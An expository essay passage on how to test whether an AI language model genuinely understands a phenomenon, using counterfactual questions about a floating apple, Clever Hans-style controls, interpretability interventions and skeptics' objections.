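*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding something as having a model of its structure that makes a person competent in cases beyond the ones they learned from. People check for this by asking someone to explain the principle, or to handle a counterfactual or an especially hard case. The definition doesn't mention bodies or feelings, so it can apply to a machine.

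To test whether a model understands why an apple rises in a swimming pool, for example, an examiner could ask what the apple would do in a denser liquid, in free fall, or if it were painted blue. Someone who understands why it floats should answer all three correctly, while an imitator should make more mistakes on versions that are less common in print. The examiner should also reword each question and repeat it in separate conversations.

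The test also needs controls. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading people's faces. Mitchell describes a similar case in which an AI system could answer questions about scientific diagrams even when researchers withheld the diagrams, because it could get the answers from the wording of the questions.

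Finally, researchers could look inside the network for a representation of the apple's density and change it. If the model is using the explanation, raising the density above that of water should change "rises" to "sinks" in every version of the question and leave the answer about blue paint unchanged. If the words came from memory, changing the density should make little difference. A positive result, together with good answers to unfamiliar questions, would be strong evidence of understanding under the 2026 definition.

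The float test would not persuade everyone. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence." Mitchell recalls a philosopher who distinguished 25 types of understanding, and some people reserve the word for beings with bodies or conscious experience. The float test doesn't test for those kinds of understanding, but the 2023 essay's apple example doesn't mention them either.
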